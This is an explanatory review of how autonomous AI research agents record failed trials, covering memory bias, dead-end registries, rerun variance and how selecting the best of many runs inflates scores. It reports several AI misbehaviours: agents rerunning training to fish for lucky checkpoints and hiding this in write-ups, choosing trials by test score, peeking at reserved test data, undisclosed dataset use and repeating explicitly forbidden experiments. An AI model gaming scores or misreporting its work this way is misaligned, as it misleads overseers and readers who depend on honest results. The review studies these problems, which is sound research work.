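Wong's harness can add log entries but never remove them. Programs outside the harness can still delete the log, and this happened after a fault in one set of 15 runs. The training script did not return to its original state between runs, so the runs did not all start from the same code. The fault was visible in the log because each entry included a fingerprint of the script, and the fingerprints should have matched. Wong repeated all 15 runs, but the scripts that launched the repeats ran outside the harness and deleted the old logs.

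Wong reports complete *provenance*, the link from a number to the trial that produced it, for all 1,445 trials. But the harness generates the identifiers from the trial's name, so even a trial that crashed without a score has an identifier for its score. Complete provenance therefore shows only that every trial has an entry, and the files behind the entry may be missing.

### Effects on reproducibility

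Nobody can rerun an experiment without its code, settings and data. A score reported without them might be correct, but readers have to take it on trust.

Without the discarded versions, readers also cannot reconstruct how the agent reached the final one. *XScientist* (2026) argues that someone who sees only the last successful experiment cannot know whether the agent changed the metric halfway through or dropped a failed comparison without reporting it. Its system exports the whole history as a graph, including bugs, repairs and abandoned branches, if the software running the experiments recorded them.

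Missing entries also hide the number of attempts, and the effect depends on which entries are missing. The 13 trials absent from Wong's second task had produced no valid scores, so they gave the agent no extra chances at a lucky one, but leaving them out makes the process look more reliable than it was. If the log had lost discarded trials instead, readers would have thought the best score came from fewer candidates than it did. The count also depends on the definition of an attempt. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* doesn't count a second run that only fixes a typo in the same experiment.

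Other people and agents repeat failures they can't see, and they may repeat visible ones too. In the 21-trial session, the agent tried a higher learning rate four times, with values between 0.012 and 0.1. It kept trying even though `results.tsv` listed the earlier failures, and every attempt failed. The author estimates that a warning after the second failure would have saved two trials, or about two minutes of computing. If each trial took hours, the same repetition would waste far more time.

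### Why a rerun may not restore a lost result

An obvious remedy for a lost result is to run the experiment again. How well this works depends on what has survived.

In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They made 584 runs, including 52 for each of six pairings of an agent harness with a language model. They scored the programs by AUC, the chance that a program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The starting program scored 0.7148.

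The scores of two runs of the same pairing, with the same data and instructions, differed by 0.0147 on average. When the researchers retrained a finished program from its saved file, its score came back to within about 0.0002. Someone who had kept the file could therefore recover the result almost exactly, while someone with only the instructions would get a different program with a different score. The typical standard deviation between runs of one pairing (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairings' average scores (0.0095).

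Researchers cannot control part of this variation, because a company that hosts a language model can change the version behind a name at any time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recorded the model names but could not record which version had answered. Wong similarly points out that the saved log is a better source for the exact wording of the experiments a hosted model proposes than asking the model again.

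The flight programs used XGBoost, a method built on decision trees, and ran on ordinary processors. For neural networks, saved code is a weaker guarantee that a result can be reproduced. *The Life of a Negative Result* reports that in 42 of the Prime Intellect runs, the agents found that the same recipe with the same seed gave slightly different results, because the graphics processors did not repeat their calculations exactly.

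*Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) measured how much scores varied in a version of autoresearch for Apple computers, using 26 five-minute runs. Repeating a recipe with new starting values for the model gave scores with a standard deviation of 0.038, even with the training data in a fixed order. A change to the model's depth improved the score by 0.353, about nine times that standard deviation, so a rerun would very probably confirm it. An edit that gained 0.02 could easily make the score worse in a rerun. These were very short runs on one small machine, about 20 training steps for the original recipe, and longer training may be less noisy. The paper also cites a study of 693 runs of unchanged code on a related benchmark, which estimated that a check with a single seed would count about one in seven useless changes as improvements.

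A failed rerun is therefore weak evidence that the original number was wrong, unless the log also records how much scores normally vary.

### Two discarded notebooks

In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn (2026), a systems researcher, describes losing track of his own project. He wanted software that could name the song while the band Goose was playing it live. He gave an autonomous system a collection of recordings and a set of rules, then let it choose and run the experiments. He called each long stretch of work a notebook.

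Work in the first notebook shifted from naming songs to studying improvisation. It produced a detector that treated the first and last ninety seconds of a track as composed, and everything between as a jam, when it lacked the real boundaries. Meiklejohn had the detector tested on 44 performances not used to design it, 38 of which were long enough to analyse. It repeatedly mistook composed passages for improvisation, and he abandoned the notebook.

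The second notebook had a written method that rejected the ninety-second rule, but the first program used the rule anyway. The method also reserved 25 recordings for a final test, but the system opened 22 of them while still developing its approach. The software didn't compare the code with the method, so nothing stopped the run. Meiklejohn gave up on this notebook after a week.

Part of the trouble was that Meiklejohn had relied on the system's reports. He thought that a researcher whose work he had to reconstruct after every run would not be autonomous. By then, as he recounts in *Science at LLM Speed* (2026), he had put two draft posts online and sent friends listening exercises based on the second notebook.

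While the second notebook was running, he had told the system to delete the first so that it could not contaminate the new work. The system removed the scripts, reports, figures and data from the main project folder. An inventory later that month found 1,120 files generated by the two notebooks in storage elsewhere. A later notebook had already used 131 of them to set a threshold. Removing them barely changed the threshold, but the system had no complete record of where its files had come from.

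Unlike an archive, the clean-up had deleted the documents that explained the failed work and kept its unlabelled measurements. Meiklejohn proposes that every generated file include its source history and that any deletion include a check of shared storage for leftovers. This is one person's account of one project, though an unflattering one. It also shows the limits of good notes, since the second notebook contained the same mistake despite an explicit warning about the ninety-second rule.

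### The cost of keeping everything

Text takes up far less storage than trained models. Two kilobytes of text for each of 100 trials comes to 200 kilobytes. The model in *Who Moved the Frontier?* has 50 million weights, which take up about 200 megabytes at four bytes each, so saving every version from a 100-trial night would take 20 gigabytes. Larger models would make this impractical.

A reasonable compromise is to keep the log entry, code and raw output of every trial, but save the trained model only for versions the agent accepted. The loop in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* saves even less, overwriting the fitted model on every run and relying on the saved script to recreate it byte for byte. This works for small models that train quickly and repeatably, but it would be risky for a neural network that took a week to train.

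Detailed records are harder to read than to store. At a minute per entry, a person would need an hour and 40 minutes to read one night's trials. Agents have trouble with long records too. Partway through their ten-week project, Safdar and Saadeldin had to require the agent to read the whole log at the start of each session, and they added a separate summary document for the agent to maintain. It is also uncertain whether detailed logs help the people who read them. Wong acknowledges having no evidence that auditors find errors faster with such a log.

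More detail can also obscure the failures that a log is meant to preserve. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes replacing research papers with packages of files written for agents. Each package includes a record of dead ends, with the hypothesis, what went wrong and the lesson. The project kept a similar record of its own work, including an entry on how adding material to the packages had lowered their score for conveying knowledge about failures. The researchers cut the code in each package by about two-thirds, hoping to bring the score back to around 80%, but it stayed at 57.5%. In the entry, they attribute this to the rest of the added material, which was still diluting the record of failures.

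## Failed trials as the agent's memory

An agent retains little of a long run because the harness condenses older text as the context window fills, and every new session starts with an empty window. By trial 90, the agent has only the information about trial 12 that it wrote to a file and has since read back.

*AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of running a Karpathy-style loop on Amazon's book recommendations. In the more expensive of the two systems, each trial took 9 to 19 hours. The agent's context window always held the full text of the best script so far and summaries of the most recent trials. This saves space, but older failures drop out unless the saved notes mention them.

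*Memory bias* is the skew in an agent's later choices when its files leave out some or all of its failures. Suppose an agent has raised the learning rate five times and it helped once. If the notes mention only the success, the agent will see one attempt and one improvement in its next session, and will probably try it again. Unlike the file-drawer problem, which misleads people who read the literature, memory bias misleads the agent that did the work.

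Agents consult records of earlier trials when they have them. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports that in one run, 57.9% of the parseable shell commands involved these shared records.

### Lab notes between sessions

Anthropic's remedy is a progress file named `CHANGELOG.md`. The file lists failed approaches, current status, completed tasks, accuracy at key points and known limitations. The agent's standing instructions tell it to read the file at the start of every session, before writing any code. Anthropic's February 2026 guide calls the failed approaches the most important part, because without them later sessions "will re-attempt the same dead ends".

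The guide's sample entry begins, "Tried using Tsit5 for the perturbation ODE, system is too stiff", and then names Kvaerno5 as the replacement. Both are numerical methods for solving differential equations. Equations are *stiff* when some quantities in them change much faster than others, which forces a method like Tsit5 to take tiny steps. The short entry gives the method, where it failed, why it failed and what to use instead. Because the entry includes the reason, an agent in a later session can tell that Tsit5 might still work well on equations that aren't stiff.

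Trehan and Chopra started keeping similar notes after losing track of their own experiments. In their January 2026 study, six Gemini 2.5 Pro agents handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, while Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Trehan and Chopra took four ideas through this process.

| Idea | Outcome | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between several agents | Failed while running | Drift from the plan, outdated habits from training data |
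| Planning with a model of a random environment | Failed at evaluation | Drift from the plan, poor experimental design |
| A new training objective for such a model | Failed at evaluation | Drift from the plan, outdated habits from training data |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training | Paper accepted at Agents4Science 2025 | Outdated habits from training data, lost memory and context |

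As sessions went on, the agents lost track of earlier decisions, settings and finished work. The coding agent often ignored the plan's *hyperparameters* (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and made up its own, which made it hard to tell which conditions an experiment had used. It also misremembered functions it had written, which led to mismatched metric calculations.

Trehan and Chopra put the settings in a configuration file and mentioned that file in every task prompt. They also had Claude Code write a log entry at the end of each session. They told it to record the work completed, the decisions made and why, and the files created or changed. They also told it not to delete, overwrite or summarise earlier entries, and not to include plans. They didn't specifically ask for failed approaches, so an agent could follow the prompt and still leave out one that led to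 no decision.

They found the logs helpful, though the growing number of files became a problem itself. They did not run the same project with and without logs. They also list memory loss as a main problem only for the idea that succeeded, so it doesn't seem to have caused the three failed attempts to fail.

### A dead-end registry for a team

Notes matter even more when several agents work on the same problem. *AutoScientists* describes nine agents, six of which run experiments and three of which, the *analysts*, propose them. Each agent runs for one short session, does one job and exits, so the agents have to coordinate through shared files. These hold the best program so far, a log of every experiment, a discussion forum and each team's queue of proposals. Each team also keeps a *dead-end registry* of failed directions, with the change in score and the reason for rejecting each one.

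An analyst uses these records as follows:

1. It compares the best program with the log to find settings that nobody has varied.
2. It ranks directions by the average size of their past effects, with a bonus for any direction that has had fewer than three trials.
3. It drafts two proposals and checks them against the registry. A proposal may fall inside a rejected range only if the analyst explains what differs from the earlier failure.
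4. It adds the proposals to the queue, where other agents can criticise them before anyone spends computing time.

The second step ranks changes by the size of their effect, whether good or bad. A change that reliably does a lot of harm therefore ranks high, and the registry has to keep it out of the queue.

When agents kept only private records, five of the six found the same first improvement, halving the batch, within their first two experiments. The paper estimates that duplicated work used up about a third of the budget. Their best score was 0.9833, against 0.9777 for the full team (lower is better). The gap is large relative to the standard deviation between seeds, which was about 0.0007, but it comes from one run of each arrangement. The comparison is also weak evidence about failure records in particular, because the private arrangement removed the analysts, the forum and the shared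 best program as well, and the duplicated experiment described here was a success rather than a failure.

In another test, the full team and a single agent running Karpathy's loop received the same list of dead ends. Both started from a program that the team had already improved. The team accepted 7 changes in 93 experiments, though one was only a new measurement of the starting program. The single agent accepted none in 100. The list identified ideas to avoid but didn't supply better ones, and the agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values.

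### Lessons from other projects

Recording a lesson doesn't ensure that later work will use it. In *Sibyl-AutoResearch*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that early versions of their system, SIBYL, saved useful warnings but didn't pass them to the agent making the next plan. SIBYL now sorts lessons by type and adds them to the instructions of the agents that need them, including agents on later projects. Lessons about experiments go to the planner and the agents that run experiments, and lessons about writing go to the writers and editors. The collection holds 416 recurring problems, 212 of them about experiments.

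In one project, SIBYL spent 54 minutes on a pilot run before finding that a supposed shortcut for a language model added a 15.2-fold overhead. It recorded in its notes that a ten-minute speed test would have caught this. The lesson concerns the order in which to run checks, so it is useful well beyond that shortcut.

In eight cases, Wang and colleagues traced a problem to a change in what the system did later, typically in the next iteration. They picked these cases by hand from their own system and don't claim that it outperforms others. They don't report how many lessons had no effect, so the eight cases show that the process can work but not how often it does.

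*MetaShare* (Bhutani, Gupta et al., 2026) shares failures between agents that rewrite their own prompts, tools and code. Each new version descends from an earlier one, so the versions form a tree. An agent on one branch would normally have little information about what went wrong on another.

After testing a change, MetaShare stores a short description of it (such as "add retry logic for malformed JSON"), the gain or loss in score, and where the change came from. Before making its next change, an agent sees up to five of the best successes and five of the worst failures descended from other parents. The failures appear under a separate heading that labels them as changes that reduced performance.

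This design still leaves some memory bias. The system pools changes that made no difference with harmful ones. When the store exceeds 100 records, the system deletes the lowest-scoring ones first, so the worst failures disappear before any success does. Only the longest runs in the study could reach that limit, but a system that ran for months would reach it routinely.

### With and without failure records

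Few experiments separate the value of recording failures from the value of having notes at all. The table shows three that come close.

| Test | No records | Successes only | Failures only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating waves, tasks solved | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Simulated household tasks | 61.2% | 86.8% | 83.8% | 96.3% |
| Predicting paper acceptance, accuracy | Not directly comparable | 0.69 | Not tested | 0.73 |

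The wave tasks come from *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*. In its system, a separate agent writes up each failure from the code and output, so the record doesn't depend on the failed agent's account. The next agent has to accept or reject each record and explain why. The agents first built 58 records, 43 of them negative, by testing numerical methods on related equations. They then had up to three rounds on each new task.

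According to the paper, the result is strong because a method that works on one equation often fails on a similar one, and the negative records show where this happens. But the result comes from only three tasks, and the failure records also contained solutions. In one successful run, the agent noted that a record gave a setting already shown to work on "the EXACT same bore IC used here", meaning the same starting wave, so it could partly look up the answer on that task.

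The same paper also tested the agent on 38 scientific programming tasks that a program could mark. The agent solved 12 on its first attempt and again solved 12 on a fresh attempt without notes. With one record of the earlier failure, it solved 14. It solved 17 after three rounds with the raw code and error messages, and 18 with a record summarising three failed rounds, though the summary had the advantage of a fourth attempt.

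One of those tasks shows how a good summary can help. The agent had tried three versions of a neural network, and each ran out of time. The record listed computing time as the common problem and included a recommendation to use a simple linear regression, which passed. When the agent saw the raw errors, it had only adjusted the network.

The household figures come from *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), which tested a Qwen model on text-based chores such as cleaning or heating an object. Memories of successes helped slightly more than memories of failures, and using both helped most. The system tests memories before storing them. Without those tests, the success rate with both kinds of memory fell to 73.4%, well below the rate for either kind alone with testing. Unreliable memories seem to be a bigger problem here than missing ones, although household chores are much more repetitive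 than research.

The last row comes from Bhutani and colleagues, who ran each version five times and report the median. The improvement from 0.69 to 0.73 is modest, and the two confidence intervals just touch. In another test, on programming problems, they replaced the true failures with shuffled ones of the same length. Accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.38, which suggests that the content of the records mattered, not just the extra text. But agents in this test could also switch to a different language model, and the full system gained 0.11 by doing so, so part of the difference may come from switching.

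*LabBook* (2026) compared ways for an agent to look back through its log. On a delivery-routing problem, an agent with short notes and free access to the log scored 0.9935 after 30 rounds. When it could see only the notes, the latest experiment and the best experiment, it scored 0.7936. With the entire history, it scored 0.8777 and cost more than twice as much. On a geometry problem, the agent that saw the best experiment did slightly better than the one with the entire history (0.8988 against 0.8885). Free access to the log gave the best score on both problems, but restricting the agent to the best experiment did much less harm on the geometry problem.

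### Failures that agents repeat anyway

A written warning doesn't always stop an agent from repeating a failed trial. In the cheaper of the two Amazon systems, the instructions said that 100 passes through the training data caused overfitting and told the agent not to test this again. The agent tested it at least six more times across several runs and failed every time. Chandran and colleagues say that agents justified such repeats by reasoning that "this time the context is different". In the more expensive system, they estimate that about five trials repeated configurations already recorded as failures. At 9 to 19 hours each, those trials took two to four days of computing.

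The warning may also contain the wrong lesson. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026) tested agents on long visual puzzles in which an early mistake can make a level impossible to finish. The agents wrote summaries of 24 failed attempts, and in every one they blamed clumsy execution or something they hadn't seen, such as a click that didn't register. None of the summaries mentioned the real cause, that the agent had run out of free holes. None of the 126 retries succeeded, and 79% ended in the same dead end. Agents that could see the full history did no better.

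These were puzzles, not experiments, but research agents can easily make the same mistake. An agent that thinks a training job failed because of a brief machine fault will run it again unchanged.

### Good ideas that a bad record rules out

The opposite danger is that an agent believes an incorrect failure record. Without any record, a later session might try the idea again. A "doesn't work" note makes that less likely, and a shared note discourages every agent that reads it. Bhutani and colleagues warn that errors can spread between branches as easily as improvements. In their example, a change makes an agent more cautious but lowers its score, so their system would store the change as something to avoid.

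*Agon* (2026), a report on building a large autonomous research system, says that a language model will drop a direction after one negative result, and calls this habit "premature abandonment". That claim is too sweeping, given that the Amazon agents made six attempts at the same failure. An agent can also give up too early and persist too long in the same project. The detector agent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave up its early ideas too quickly but never gave up its overall approach.

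*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that interpreting a negative result takes domain knowledge that no prompt can supply. The evidence from Prime Intellect suggests that some models can already do part of this interpretation without help.

### The Prime Intellect runs

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, covers 153 runs by 18 models on the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun. The goal of this contest is to train a language model with 124 million weights to an error below 3.28 on validation text in as few steps as possible. A step is one adjustment of the weights, and an *optimizer* is the procedure that decides how to adjust them. The agents started with a script that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

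Each run had eight powerful graphics processors and no internet access, and the longest lasted more than eight days. The agent's instructions were never to stop or ask for help. Another language model checked the runs every hour for cheating, but the company dropped these checks after hundreds of reports with no cheating found. The table shows the best result for six of the models.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days |
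|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

The running times differ a lot, but Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared the models at equal time or after equal numbers of experiments. After 24 hours, Fable 5 was 35 steps ahead of Opus 5 and 150 ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps at that point, so the order of the top two was uncertain.

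Almost all the models found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed in how they ran experiments and what they concluded from them. The weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after running one seed and treated their own crashes as evidence against an idea. They also discarded gains that were too small to set a record alone. Grok 4.5's mistaken rejections of row normalisation are the clearest case.

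An agent that tests an edit with only one seed can record a real improvement as a failure. Suppose an edit improves the score by one standard deviation of the noise between seeds, and the noise is normally distributed. If the agent runs the old and new recipes *n* times each and compares the averages, the new one will look worse with probability Φ(−√(*n*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With one run of each, this probability is 24%, so the agent would reject about a quarter of improvements of this size. The probability falls to 11% with three runs of each and 2% with eight.

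The stronger models ran borderline ideas on three seeds. They ran eight, the number needed to claim a record, only when their noise estimate justified it. The noise figure in the instructions was slightly too high, which would make some real gains look like chance. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise for itself, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Some agents also compared two recipes on the same seed, which let them detect smaller differences without extra compute.

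The stronger models also went back to old results when the recipe changed. Opus 5 revived an edit to β2, which controls how much weight the optimizer gives to older training steps. When Fable 5 ran out of changes that helped individually, it began testing pairs of changes that had each made things worse alone. Some pairs helped, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

Some successful changes also stopped helping later. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new normalisation had made them useless. After each addition, the stronger models removed parts of the recipe to see which ones still helped. A log therefore needs to include the conditions under which each result was obtained, for successes as well as failures.

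Prime Intellect calls retesting one of the key components of these models' success. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show how much retesting contributed. The company didn't test a strong model without retesting or require a weak one to retest, and the stronger models may just write code with fewer bugs. It also let only the most promising run of each model continue past about 24 hours. Retesting is probably most useful in a contest like this one, where small changes interact and every trial ends in a score.

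### When to try again

Opus 5 revisited a failed idea because the recipe had changed. The Amazon agents gave much the same excuse for repeating failed ideas, but Opus 5 could name the change. A useful log entry should let a later agent tell these situations apart without relying on its enthusiasm for the idea.

*AutoScientists* requires a proposal in a rejected range to explain what is different, which is a good start. Wong uses a similar test to measure wasted work. His "repeated-bad rate" is the share of proposals that repeat a rejected change for the same purpose without a new reason to expect success. An agent can still pass either test by inventing a difference unrelated to the failure. A failed trial's log entry has to give the suspected cause, so that a later agent can check whether the difference affects it.

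An entry should also record how widely the failure applies. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* labels each failure as local to the attempt, limited to certain conditions, or general. It then recommends retrying, changing the method, narrowing the claim or abandoning the route. A crash would normally be local. An agent should call a failure general only after it has seen the idea fail under several different conditions.

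The Amazon warning about 100 passes through the data included a cause, overfitting, but not the conditions under which it applies. A better version, with invented details, might read: "100 passes overfit on this dataset with the current regularisation. They did worse than 40 passes on all three seeds, by more than the seed noise. Retry only if the dataset at least doubles or the regularisation gets stronger." An agent could check each detail against the current script, and would have no reason to repeat the test just because a new session had begun.

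How readily an agent should retry a failed trial depends on how long the trial takes. In the Amazon system, a trial took between 6 and 52 minutes, so an occasional unnecessary retest did little harm. When a trial takes 19 hours, the agent should first look for a smaller experiment that could show whether the original cause of failure is gone.

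## How choosing the best of many trials inflates a result

Every trial is another chance for a high score to come up by luck, whether the agent is sensibly retesting an old idea or repeating a failure for no reason. If the final report contains only the highest score, that score will be too high on average. The size of the error depends mainly on how many trials the agent ran and how noisy they were.

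### A hundred useless edits

Suppose an agent tests an edit that has no effect, and counts it as a success if the p-value is below *a*. The edit will pass by luck with probability *a*. If the agent tests *n* such edits independently, all of them fail with probability (1 − *a*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ. At the usual level of *a* = 0.05, this is 64% for 20 edits and 99.4% for 100.

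AI agents doing machine learning research mostly compare scores without p-values. Suppose every version of a script has a true score (its average over many seeds) of 70, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. If scores are normally distributed, the best of *n* runs will average 70 + *c*ₙ, where *c*ₙ is the average of the largest of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of *c*ₙ is about 1.87 for 20 runs and 2.51 for 100.

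| Useless edits tried | Chance of a false success at 0.05 | Average best score | Chance that some edit reaches 72.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70.0 | 0.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 71.2 | 3% |
| 20 | 64% | 71.9 | 12% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72.5 | 46% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 73.2 | 99.8% |

The last column shows why a reader needs to know *n*. A score of 72.5 is 2.5 standard errors above the baseline of 70. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, which is 1 point here because each score comes from one run.) A reader who assumes there was only one trial will calculate a 0.6% chance of getting such a score by luck, and will be impressed. With 100 trials, the chance of getting at least one such score by luck is nearly 50%.

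The inflation grows slowly with the number of trials. Going from 100 to 1,000 trials adds 0.7 points, whereas doubling the noise would double the total inflation.

A keep-or-revert loop that tested only useless edits would also leave a history that looks like progress. The first edit has a one in two chance of beating the baseline, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. Over 100 edits these chances add up to 4.2, so the agent would keep about four edits by luck, most of them early. A graph of its best score would rise quickly and then level off, much as it would if the agent were making real progress and running out of ideas.

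By this standard, the autoresearch run on Garry's List did far better than luck. The agent kept 15 of 83 changes, and luck alone would account for about four. Some of the 15 may have been simplifications, though, which Karpathy's rules let the agent keep even if they don't improve the score.

### When some edits really help

Real edits differ in quality, so the trial with the best score is usually both better and luckier than average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works out how much of that trial's lead comes from quality rather than luck. The term *winner's curse* comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

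In their model, the edits' true effects have standard deviation *s*, and each measurement adds independent noise with standard deviation *e*. On average, a fraction *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the winner's measured lead over the average edit is real. If *s* and *e* are both 1 point, the best of 100 edits will seem about 3.5 points better than the average edit but will actually be about 1.8 points better. The agent is still right to choose that edit, but reporting a 3.5-point lead would overstate the improvement.

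Harmful edits make the overstatement worse, even if the agent tests only one at a time. Suppose an edit lowers the true score by 1 point, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent will accept such an edit 16% of the time. Hu and Tang calculate that the measured effect of accepted edits is too high by about 1.5 points on average, so the edits appear to raise the score by about half a point each when they actually lower it by 1 point.

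### Trials that share their luck

The table assumes that the trials are independent and that the agent knows the baseline's true score. An agent that runs the baseline only once compares every edit with the same score, which may be high or low by chance. The difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, so an edit has to score 3.5 points above the baseline run to be 2.5 standard errors ahead. The chance that at least one of 100 useless edits does so is about 17%, down from 46%.

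However, the false successes now tend to occur in groups. If the baseline run happened to score 68, about six of the 100 useless edits would count as successes, and their results would seem to confirm one another. Running the baseline several times can prevent this with little extra compute.

Similar trials mostly share the noise that comes from the choice of test questions, but not the noise that comes from random seeds. Two nearly identical models will get mostly the same questions wrong, so an easy set of questions raises both scores, and testing a hundred such models adds few extra chances of a high score. But each run with a new seed is another chance of a high score, even if the code is identical. So running one script with 100 seeds inflates the best score as much as testing 100 different useless edits.

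### Inflation in real loops

Hu and Tang measured the effect in loops where Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instructions and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of questions. The tasks were classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. The researchers also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop could not use.

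The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the set-up.

In the preregistered part of the study, loops that chose between versions using 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on unseen questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The model predicted the average overstatement of the first accepted edits well (9.0 points against an observed 9.1 with 16 questions), but it was wrong by several points for some tasks, so using it to correct the result of a single run would be risky.

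Small question sets can inflate the scores that widely used tools report. Hu and Tang tested GEPA and MIPROv2, two programs that automatically improve instructions. With 16 validation questions, the programs' own scores overstated the gains by 26 and 7 points. Sixteen questions is very few. Karpathy's loop scores each edit on a large amount of text, so most of its noise probably comes from seeds and other differences between runs.

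A lucky score may also block later progress, because every new edit has to beat it. Hu and Tang found that the measured gains of edits accepted against an earlier winner were inflated less than the model predicted, which is consistent with the winner's inflated score being harder to beat. They did not isolate the cause. In the one setting where they drew new questions every round, the final gain did not improve.

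Agents can sometimes catch these errors themselves. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a run in which an agent was selecting data for further training of a language model. Before that training, the model had scored 0.4732 on an instruction-following test, and the agent thought it had found a way to reach 0.52. The gain, which notes on the run call "a phantom 0.52 result", disappeared when the agent moved to the full test of 541 prompts.

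### Choosing by the test score

The inflation is hardest to detect when the agent chooses among trials by their test-set results, because the reported number then looks like an independent check. Luo and colleagues tested whether the scoring steps in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 select trials this way.

They first had the systems carry out 20 research projects on an invented task, in which a program had to learn a hidden rule about sequences of coloured shapes. From each project's logs, they picked five candidate experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then made a second version of each set by reversing only the test scores, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score.

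Each system chose from each set ten times, making 200 choices per condition. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen similarly in both conditions.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
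| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems picked the candidate with the worst training and validation results more often once it was given the best test score. Agent Laboratory picked it 10% of the time, up from 1%. The AI Scientist v2 had never picked it before the change, but then picked it almost half the time.

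These results show that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates an ordinary result. Validation and test scores normally roughly agree, so a careful researcher would suspect a bug if a model did best on validation data and worst on test data. The test set in these projects had 10,000 examples, so the standard error from sampling them was at most half a point. Choosing the best of five equally good candidates would therefore inflate the score by only about 0.6 points. The same design would inflate scores much more with a small test set or hundreds of candidates.

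The systems are also old. Luo and colleagues published the study in 2025, and they had to replace one of The AI Scientist v2's original models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with o3-mini because Anthropic had withdrawn it. The harness caused much of the problem by giving test results to the scoring step, and a newer model would not change that, though it might recognise that it should not choose by test score. Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes used other datasets without disclosing it.

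### Rerunning a method until it looks good

Newer agents have inflated their results without trying different ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to beat a strong baseline by inventing a method for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a method that human researchers had described in a recent paper that neither model had seen.

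*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports that both agents struggled, began repeating nearly identical training runs, and then submitted the best result for each dataset. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, while GPT-5.6 Sol did not mention them in its own write-up.

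Choosing the best run separately for each dataset is especially misleading. Suppose an agent runs a useless method ten times on four datasets, with independent noise of 1 point on each. If it submits the run with the best average, that average will be about 0.8 points too high. If it picks the best run for each dataset, the average will be about 1.5 points too high, and probably no single run will have achieved all four scores.

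After Epoch AI excluded the gains from reruns, Fable 5's method showed no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method had a small real effect. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. At equal training time, and counting only the permitted part of the method, it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain.

Owen and Bye call the reruns likely reward hacking, meaning that the agents raised the score without doing what the task intended, but they are unsure how much was intentional cheating and how much was confusion. They also tested only two models on a single task. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, by contrast, found no hidden experiments in their two six-day runs. This may be because their agents could write a paper about a negative result, whereas InnovationEval asked for a method that beat a baseline.

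### Search winners on fresh seeds

If selection has inflated a score, the score should tend to fall when someone repeats the trial with new seeds. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, gives a small example that did not involve language models. He searched for reward settings that would help a program learn, by trial and error, to solve tasks in simple simulated rooms. He used two search methods, CMA-ES, which concentrated on settings similar to those that had already scored well, and random search.

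Each method tried 120 candidates, with three seeds on each of two tasks. Metoyer then took the top three from each method and retrained them with ten new seeds per task. The scores below are success rates averaged over training.

| Search method | Score during the search | Score on new seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
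| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

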